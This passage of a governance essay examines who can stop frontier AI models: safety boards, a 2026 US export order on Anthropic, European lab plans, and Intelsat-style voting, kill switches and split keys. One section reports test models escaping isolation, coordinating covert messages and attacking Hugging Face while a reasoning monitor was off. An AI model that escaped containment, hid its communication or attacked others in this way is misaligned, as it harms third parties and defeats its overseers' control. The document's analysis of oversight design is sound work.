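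The board may have had trouble with OpenAI too. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to Murati, chief executive Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board's review. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". AI Directory identifies the body as the deployment safety board. Murati testified under oath, which makes her account stronger evidence than an anonymous interview, but it is still one person's account of a private conversation.

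A board can block only the launches it is asked to review, so a team that decides whether its own model needs a review can avoid a veto without breaking any voting rule. With a control based on CERN's beam interlock, an AI data centre could keep a model from being loaded for outside users until the board had entered its authorisation, and neither company would then have to rely on the other's word.

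### A panel to verify AGI

The two companies also made some of their rights depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The charter's definition is too vague for a contract, and in December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on another. Under that definition, AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total.

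Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. That month the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The panel could not declare AGI by itself, but it became a second veto player because a declaration would now need its agreement as well as OpenAI's. The default favoured Microsoft, which kept its existing rights until both had agreed. OpenAI did not announce who would choose the experts or how they would vote.

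The panel had no power to stop a model. Its finding would have changed who could use OpenAI's technology and who got paid.

| Microsoft's right | Under the October 2025 agreement | Under the April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | Not covered in the announcement |
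| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Sole cloud provider for access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface | Until AGI | Ended |

In February 2026 the companies still described the definition of AGI and the procedure as unchanged. Two months later Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder reports that the companies removed it. They are probably right, although the contract is not public.

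The partners had replaced a trigger that nobody could measure with fixed dates. Dates work for dividing revenue, but a dangerous ability can appear at any time, so a consortium would still need some kind of test. It would be wise not to make payments depend on the result. If a finding will move billions of dollars from one partner to another, both will put pressure on the expert who makes it, and the partner that stands to gain will struggle to persuade the other that it is sincere.

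### OpenAI's own safety committee

The power to stop a release is much better documented for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee that year.

A year later OpenAI reorganised itself into a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions for not opposing the change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and the company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions that concern safety and security. The committee can halt a model's release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.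 Its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests. The chair may attend all of the company's board meetings but may not be a board member. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases.

Microsoft owned about 27% of the new company but got no formal say in the committee's decisions, because the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general cannot stop a model under these undertakings either. California can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but that would probably be too slow to prevent a launch. OpenAI must warn California before making material changes to the committee's authority.

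The committee has used its power. In November 2025, Kolter told a reporter that it could request delays until the company had dealt with particular risks, but declined to say whether it had ever done so (Fortune (2025)). As a witness in Musk's lawsuit, he testified that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice, that it had delayed others many times by asking for more information, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quoted this testimony in a September 2026 update. It found the testimony encouraging but noted that nobody outside knows which models he meant or why the committee wanted to wait.

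The committee's power before a release is less clear. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 AI agents had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. Staff had noticed agents communicating as early as May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. It learned that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

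This was a missed chance to halt the tests, and no partner's veto caused it. Staff could have stopped the tests at any time, but they had misjudged the danger, and the software meant to monitor the models' reasoning was not running on these tests. Nobody has disclosed whether the safety committee knew of the earlier warnings. Its remit includes model development, so it could arguably have intervened, but the memorandum expressly mentions only a halt on releases. The campaign found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has any staff of its own.

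It is also not fully independent. When the campaign published its update, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised that, within a year of the reorganisation, it would add a second director who served only the nonprofit. That September it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the committee (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026)). He joined both boards, so his appointment does not fulfil the promise.

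### The order of 12 June 2026

All these bodies depend on agreements that the companies signed, but the US government needed no such agreement. It began with an order to one company, and by October 2026 it had built what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the order in a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top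 AI models* (News Times, 2026), which cites a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw.

The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. Anthropic described the product as one "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It could stop the models that quickly because users reached them over the internet and the weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled, so no customer had a copy to keep running.

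The government did not publish the order, so what is known of its legal basis comes from people who saw the letter and from lawyers' analysis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Members of Congress understood that Lutnick had relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

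The reported contents of the letter fit that provision. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Bloomberg's reporters found nothing in the letter to show why the restrictions were necessary, so Lutnick seems to have named a danger without giving evidence for it.

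Lawyers disagreed about whether the export rules cover this case. Under those rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face but noted that the rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software on American servers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to close that gap. The Trump administration had scrapped a Biden-era rule that put model weights on the list of controlled technology. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the department has said that "potential access" to technology is not a release.

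### An alarm from a business partner

The two sides gave different accounts of what had prompted the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said that the government had known about these before the release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

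The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. If so, a minority investor went to a government that had the power to order a halt, and set off one that the company's management opposed. A partner that loses a vote in a consortium could try the same thing if the host state is receptive.

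The disagreement over the flaw makes it hard to tell whether the order was a justified or a false halt. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). One department could therefore order a halt on a single alarm, and the rule that allows this was the most prone to false halts in the example of the seven partners.

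Some people also suspected that safety was not the only motive. According to the R Street Institute, President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. When the June order came, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut Anthropic off, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but a host state can also use its security powers in political disputes, and partners may not be able to tell whether it is doing so when its reasons are secret.

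Anthropic did not oppose such a power in principle. A few days before the letter, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that an outside assessment found unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

### Who could appeal, and how access returned

Anthropic could apply for licences, negotiate or sue. Gizmodo reported during the shutdown that the company had not gone to court. A lawsuit would have been difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most rules on judicial review. It would also have been slow, as Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's label in a federal appeals court, and that case had gone on for about three months.

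Users abroad had even fewer options. Lutnick had written to Anthropic, so a hospital or ministry in another country was not a party to the order and had no obvious way to contest it. Foreign governments could raise the matter only through diplomacy. Axios reported that Lutnick led meetings alongside the G7 summit that month on widening access to advanced models. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) predicted that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could switch it off.

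Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, the Monday after the order. By 27 June the department had let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). DW described the organisations as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Everyone else had to wait until 30 June, when the department ended the controls on both models (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026)). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

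Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, and to work with the government on standards and future releases. Restarting the models took more than two weeks of bargaining, although stopping them had taken only one signature and a few hours. The bargaining was necessary because the company now needed the department's consent, which the department used to obtain new promises.

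Those promises outlasted the order, and other companies soon faced similar limits. On 2 June, the president had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing new models and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). After June, a company that declined such a request had reason to expect an order, and when the administration completed its voluntary framework in August, the Center for American Progress called it "voluntary" in name only.

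As of October the framework was still unpublished. Conner lists several questions this leaves open, such as which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. In a consortium with an American member, such a restriction could keep the other members from ever receiving the model they have paid for.

### What this means for partners abroad

A frontier model can run only while its developer, the operator of its computers and the state where those computers are located all allow it, so any one of them can stop it. A consortium's council adds another condition but cannot remove any of these. Suppose that seven governments jointly own a model and its computers are in the territory of one member, the host. If the council votes six to one to keep the model running and the host casts the only vote against, the model stops. If the council votes six to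 one to shut it down and the host disagrees, somebody in the host's territory still has to carry out the decision. The host could forbid that or order the operator to keep the model running.

The French regulator that stopped ITER's assembly also belonged to the host state, but ITER's members had accepted its authority in their founding agreement, and it gave detailed written reasons. Anthropic's foreign customers had made no such agreement, and they learned of the order when the service stopped working.

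The terms of the American order also matter more than its accidental effect. Lutnick restricted foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. A consortium would know which country each of its users and staff came from, so the same order could cut off every foreign partner while the host's own agencies and companies kept a working model. This would feel like a halt to the partners abroad, but any danger from the model's behaviour would remain. The danger could even grow, since the order would exclude foreign engineers who might be needed to repair the system. Rozenshtein raised the same concern about Anthropic's foreign researchers.

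Allies might receive better treatment than anonymous customers. The list of approved organisations in late June shows that the department can exempt organisations by name, and Washington would presumably hesitate to cut off governments that had helped to pay for a model. A treaty could strengthen their position by requiring the host to give notice, publish its grounds and treat all partners alike. But few governments would give up their emergency security powers entirely, and whoever controls an approved list could still remove a partner from it.

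Giving each partner a copy of the weights would protect them against exclusion, but any partner that rejected a halt could then ignore it, which was also the weakness of the Iran snapback. If the reports are accurate, the Indian test of GPT-4 happened this way with only two partners.

Partners who want neither outcome need a way to control the single copy remotely. Some plans for an international AGI project would share the stop switches among several states. A simpler design would make the computers depend on regular authorisations from several partners, so that a partner abroad could stop the system by withholding its own. This would give foreign partners a trigger right, but only as long as the host did not seize the site and bypass the lock. It would not help partners who worry that the host will turn the system off.

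## The European Future AI Initiative and plans for a "CERN for AI"

Foreign customers could do little when the US government cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. Less than six months later, on 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission announced their own AI laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in Paris. It is part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

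### What the founders have agreed

EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory that practises open science. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), its founders want it to take on projects that are "too long-term for private venture capital alone" and need more computing power than universities have. The founding companies, which include the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, have committed €800 million over five years. The governments plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year over the same period (GPUs are the processors that train AI models).

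That is the output of about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, it would be worth €200 million a year, compared with €160 million a year from the companies. Either side could therefore seriously damage the project by pulling out. A computing centre could cut the laboratory off within seconds, while a company that stopped paying would hurt it over months.

The founders want to set EFAI up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal entity that the Commission creates by decision when at least three member states apply. The founding states write its governance rules into its statutes (European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)*). When EFAI launched, the Commission had not yet approved the EDIC but promised to speed up the process. EFAI therefore had no binding statutes, and no rule yet determined who could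 stop a training run or hold back a release. It does have an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS research institute (Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom*, 2026), but the committee is not a veto player because it only gives advice.

EU law requires every EDIC to have an assembly of members, which takes the main decisions, and a director, whom the assembly appoints. The Commission attends the assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities that centrally managed EU programmes help pay for. If such a programme were paying for a training run, the Commission could block a decision to publish the model or a decision to stop the run.

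Four of EFAI's founders, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy, already founded an EDIC for shared digital infrastructure in October 2025, which other member states can join at any time (European Commission's *Commission to launch Digital Commons EDIC to support sovereign European digital infrastructure* (2025)). The European Commission published the essential parts of the EDIC's statutes in an annex to the decision that created it. If EFAI's founders also let other states join later, they should decide in advance how the number of votes needed for a stop will rise with the membership.

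EFAI seems to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission were preparing a year earlier. In January, the earlier initiative was due to launch in late March (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*). In February, its funding, location and leadership were still undecided (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*). If EFAI is the same project, it started eight months late but with seven governments behind it instead of two. The founders can still agree on a halting rule before they have a model.

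### The blueprint for a "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different plans. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, used it in February 2025 for a plan for very large data centres. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has a more detailed design for a laboratory in its blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*. Member governments would control the institution with support from two expert boards, and there would be different tiers of membership.

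Tiers could make such a laboratory easier to run. A lower-tier member without a veto cannot shrink the winset, so the founders could admit partners with very different views without making the rules harder to change. But a lower-tier member might be more exposed to an accident than the countries that decide, and it might then want a trigger right, even without any say over budgets or research.

The expert boards would affect a halt only if the founding agreement required their consent or let them act first. If a model needed a board's approval before going to outside users, the experts would be in much the same position as the French regulator at ITER. If they could only recommend a stop, the governments could leave the system running by doing nothing.

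CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, an assessment of the French and German plan, called for a clear mission, appropriate security measures and "agile governance". Speed and security may conflict. A laboratory that keeps its model on a few well-guarded machines is easier to halt, but it has to turn away some researchers its partners want to involve.

CFG's blueprint proposes a Joint Undertaking under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU create bodies to carry out its research programmes. The national ministers in the EU's Council would have to adopt the founding regulation, on a proposal from the Commission, so countries that stay out of the laboratory would still vote on its rules and on later changes. Founders of an EDIC have more control over their statutes.

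### How EuroHPC divides the power to block

EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking that buys and runs supercomputers for the EU and other participating countries, shows how such a body can allocate votes. In February 2026, EuroHPC and the Commission launched a competition to fund one project that will train a frontier AI model (European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026)).

Under EuroHPC's 2021 regulation, the EU holds half the votes on the governing board, and the Commission casts them as a block. On general matters, the participating states share the other half equally. If the board cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs the EU's votes and at least half of the states' votes. An absent state counts as a vote against.

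If 36 states take part, the EU and 18 states can pass a proposal. It takes 19 states to block one, while the EU can block one alone. For some decisions about particular machines, however, states' votes are proportional to their contributions. If three states paid 60%, 25% and 15% of the national share, the largest contributor could also block these decisions alone, and it and the EU could pass them without the other two states.

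A laboratory with these rules would be very unlike CERN, where nobody has a veto over ordinary decisions. If its models ran until the board voted to stop them, the Commission could keep a model running even if all 36 states wanted to stop it. If permission to run expired every six months, the Commission could shut a model down by refusing to renew it. Founders uneasy about giving one institution so much power could limit the EU's veto to budgets and let a smaller group of members suspend a model.

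### A dangerous result on three computers

Suppose a European laboratory is training a model on the large EuroHPC supercomputers in Finland, Germany and Italy. Halfway through, a test shows that the model can break into well-defended networks without human help.

Staff at any of the three centres can cancel the job on their own machine. If each machine needs the others' results to continue, this stops the whole run. The other two centres can then restart it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. If each centre supplied a third of the computing and 60 days of work were left, the remaining two would need 90 days, or somewhat more if they had to reorganise the work. One centre can therefore pause the training but can't end it, unless the partners have agreed that nobody may restart without its consent.

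Stopping the training also leaves the dangerous ability in place, because the checkpoint already has it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Training it might use thousands of GPUs, but about a dozen with 100 gigabytes of memory each could run it, so any partner with a checkpoint could keep using it without the other two centres. Cutting computing time is a good way to stop a model from becoming more capable, but it does little to stop people from using the existing version.

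| Step | Who could take it | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the job at one centre | That centre's staff, or the government of the country where it stands | Saved copies, and training at the other centres after a restart |
| Cancel the whole run | The laboratory's director, if the statutes allow it, or all three centres | Saved copies |
| Stop paying | The companies | The current run, probably for months |
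| Keep the weights secret | Everyone who has a copy, acting together | Use of the model inside the project |
| Order a withdrawal from the market | The Commission, under the AI Act | Copies that people have already downloaded |

Secrecy is the hardest of these steps to secure, because it fails if any one holder publishes the weights or has them stolen. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of doing either, the chance of a leak is 14% with three holders and 40% with ten. This resembles the unilateralist's curse. Voting rules help only a little, because they bind only people who intend to obey them. Storing the checkpoints at one centre, or encrypting them so that two partners must cooperate to open them, would reduce the number of people who could publish alone.

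As regulator under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also make a company or laboratory restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and it has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A recent GPU might manage 400 trillion useful calculations a second, so one year's allocation of 100 million GPU hours would yield about 1.4 × 10²⁶, and EFAI could cross the threshold with less than a tenth of it. Publishing the weights free of charge would not exempt such a model from those duties.

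The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it would probably be more useful for stopping a release than a training run. The Commission's independence is also questionable, because it helped launch EFAI and has promised to speed up its approval. The regulator that stopped ITER's assembly, by contrast, had no part in running the project. Commission officials might still be strict with a laboratory they support, but to halt it they would have to admit that a project they had backed was unsafe.

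### Once the weights are public

EFAI could keep its commitment to open science without publishing the weights of every model, since scientists can share their methods and results while withholding a particular model. But if publication were the default, vetoes would make it harder to keep a dangerous model private.

Meta's experience with LLaMA, a language model it announced in February 2023, shows how little a developer can do once a model's weights have leaked. Meta offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. The model became public without anyone voting to release it, and a later vote could not have reversed that.

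A consortium that has published its weights can still shut down its own service, ask large websites to remove the files and refuse to release a successor. It can also warn the owners of vulnerable software and help them fix it, which may be the most useful response to a model that is good at breaking into networks. Governments can ban the model's use, but a ban will mostly affect people who obey the law. None of these measures amounts to a halt, and anyone with a copy and enough GPUs can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

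There is a serious case for publishing the model anyway. A public model protects partners from exclusion by the host state, as a private copy for each partner would. Outside researchers can examine it and may find faults that its developers missed. Small countries that could never outvote the largest contributor would have the same model as everyone else. These benefits come from removing everybody's power to stop the model, so they are weakest if it turns out to be unsafe.

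Delaying publication would preserve some of both. The laboratory could first let people use the model through its own servers, where it can still switch the model off, and publish the weights several months later if no serious problem appears. The founders could also let any two of EFAI's seven governments postpone publication. In the earlier example of seven partners, a two-alarm rule caught nearly every dangerous system but also stopped some safe ones. Here a false alarm would only delay a safe model by a few months, which would be acceptable provided that the governments ran their own tests instead of all relying on one laboratory's report.

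### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that IBM and Meta founded in 2023, has a different plan for international cooperation. In its Project Tapestry, national partners would divide the training among themselves instead of pooling their resources in one laboratory.

In the usual methods for this kind of training, each participant trains a copy of the current model on its own computers, often with data that it does not want to send abroad, and sends back the changes to the model's weights. A coordinator combines the changes and distributes the new version, and the cycle repeats. Participants can keep their data at home, but each needs a working copy of the model.

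If Tapestry's partners train in this way, any of them could leave without stopping the others. The coordinator could stop combining the changes, which would end work on the joint version, but each partner would still have the latest copy and could continue alone or with a few others. A complete halt would need every partner's cooperation, whatever their voting rule.

A single laboratory using computers in several countries can avoid this weakness by keeping the complete model under its own control, storing the checkpoints in one place and giving the other centres only the parts they need for their share of the calculations. This would slow the work if data had to travel long distances, and the partners would depend on whoever guards the full copy. EFAI's founders will have to choose between these arrangements when they decide how to use their 100 million hours, and the choice could affect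 their power to stop a model more than the number of votes they write into the statutes.

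## Intelsat and the designs for an international AGI project

EFAI's founders still have to write their voting rules, but a much fuller set exists for a larger, proposed project. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill drafted a plan for several governments to build AGI together. The plan includes vote shares, stop switches and a treaty in plain English. He modelled it on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites.

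### Votes in proportion to telephone calls

In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US could have built the network alone but chose to have partners to win support abroad during the Cold War, especially in developing countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but realised they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get.

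Each member's quota set its share of the votes, costs and ownership. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, so the heaviest users had the most votes. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Partners in a weighted voting system still have to bargain over what to measure, even though the system may look objective.

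The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61 votes for the US, 8.4 for Britain, 6.1 each for France and West Germany, and fewer for everyone else. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, shrinking the existing members' shares in proportion, so the US would always keep at least 50.6%. (Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1%, but that would have let it fall just below half.)

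The governing committee tried to act unanimously. If it could not, it decided ordinary matters by a majority of the votes cast, which the US could win alone. But the US could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required other members with a combined total of at least 8.5 votes.

On fourteen subjects, including budgets, large contracts and launches, the votes in favor had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. The US was the largest member, with 61 votes, so a decision needed 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so any decision needed the support of both the US and other members with at least 12.5 votes.

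### How a 60-day clock ended a European veto

The US had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to Europe. Together the three had 8.5 votes, four fewer than the US needed. The Europeans had 30.5, so they could block any of the fourteen subjects if they voted together.

That power lasted only 60 days on the most urgent of these matters. If the committee had not agreed by then on the type of satellite system for basic global coverage, or on a budget item, contract or launch for the first phases of the network, the required margin fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5.

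| Members voting with the US | Votes besides the US's | Enough at first? | Enough after 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

After 60 days, the US could therefore go ahead without any European votes if Canada, Australia and Japan all agreed. If Japan had sided with Europe, the decision would have stayed blocked. Britain's support alone, in place of the three countries', would have left the US a tenth of a vote short.

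Forethought reports that most of Intelsat's decisions were unanimous. The time limit on objections probably influenced governments before it ran out, since a European government that knew its objection would expire had good reason to settle early.

New members also threatened the European veto, because the margins stayed fixed while existing members' quotas shrank. If newcomers had taken their full 17%, the Europeans would have had about 25 votes, and the members outside Europe and the US about 24. With support from enough newcomers, the US could then have reached even the 12.5-vote margin without Europe, so Europe could have lost its veto on all fourteen subjects without any change to the rule.

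Intelsat lowered the voting margin required for approval after two months. This favoured partners who wanted to build, because no contract or launch could go ahead without an agreement. An AI consortium that used the same rule to approve training runs would weaken safety objections, because a group of partners that withheld approval could lose its veto once the two months had passed. If the system instead ran by default and halting it required a vote, a threshold that fell over time would help the partners who wanted to stop.

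The fourteen subjects did not include switching off a satellite, so the US could presumably have made that decision alone. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private American company set up under a 1962 law, also managed the whole system. An oral history from COMSAT History describes the early organisation as "very much a creature of the United States".

The other members had accepted this partly because the agreements were temporary. New agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat. According to Forethought, the new board needed either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors to make substantive decisions. With 40% of the votes, the US could prevent a two-thirds majority, but it could not block a proposal that every other governor supported.

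### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) proposes a project founded by nine countries. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than they can. Five of the founders already share intelligence (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four matter to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later.

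The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop AGI. Members would need the project's permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. EFAI would take about seven years to do that many calculations with its planned computing time. Countries outside the project that accepted the limit would get a share of the profits and access to some of the models. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

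MacAskill wants this near-monopoly largely because it would let the project slow down. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI is speeding up its own development. Partners with no rival close behind lose less by stopping, which weakens one of their main reasons to resist a halt. But a monopoly also concentrates power, and MacAskill is unsure whether his plan would be better than well-regulated private development.

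MacAskill's solution to slow decision-making is to give the other countries a say over only a few decisions and let the US run the project day to day, as Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains. Forethought describes most of this research as work in progress and has no current plans to take it further. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong.

### Who would win the votes

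The US would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that keep to the training limit. Companies, individuals and other countries could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their shares.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the principles it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The US could block any of these alone, since everyone else would have at most 48% of the votes. Any four founders could also block them, however few shares they held. For example, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands could together keep a model from the public even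 if every other member wanted to release it.

Stopping is not on the list of major decisions. "When to deploy a model" might cover withdrawing one from use, but it hardly covers halting a training run. That would presumably be an ordinary decision, which the US could make by itself. The US could also defeat any motion to halt, and vote to resume a run it had stopped. The other members would have more influence over the project's responsible scaling policy, a set of rules about which safeguards must be in place before a model becomes more capable. The draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote to adopt the policy, so the allies could insist on a stopping threshold before consenting.

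The same draft also weakens the allies' position by requiring two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but not the separate consent of six founders. If all shares count toward the total, the US needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds, almost exactly what the other founders hold together. But the draft does not specify whether non-voting shares count. If they do not, and companies buy the whole 23%, the US holds 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. It might have the same majority on the first day, before anyone has bought those shares.

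On that reading, the US alone could deploy a model, publish its weights or amend the treaty. MacAskill clearly did not intend this, since he wants major decisions to constrain American power. Requiring the founders' separate consent again would prevent this. Keeping the total at 100 would help less, because the US might need only a few friendly votes.

### Shared switches and split keys

MacAskill would also give the allies two powers that do not depend on voting. Half of the project's computing would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and its data centres would have kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to".

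That phrase could mean either that any one founder can stop the computers or that all nine must act together. The first reading is much more likely, because MacAskill intends the switches to protect the other founders if the US tries to seize the project, and a switch that needed American consent couldn't do that. Even on that reading, it is unclear whether a founder could shut down every data centre or only some of them, and who may turn them back on.

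The second power is over the model's weights. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt them and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed. Cryptographers already know how to split a key this way. One method uses a polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and gives each founder a different point on its curve. Any six points are enough to reconstruct the key, but five fit every possible key equally well and so reveal nothing about it.

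Splitting the key makes theft much harder. At the 5% risk per holder assumed earlier, nine complete copies of the weights would carry a 37% chance of a leak. If a leak required six of the nine holders to give away their parts, the chance would be about one in a million. But if four founders lost their parts or refused to use them, no one could use the model.

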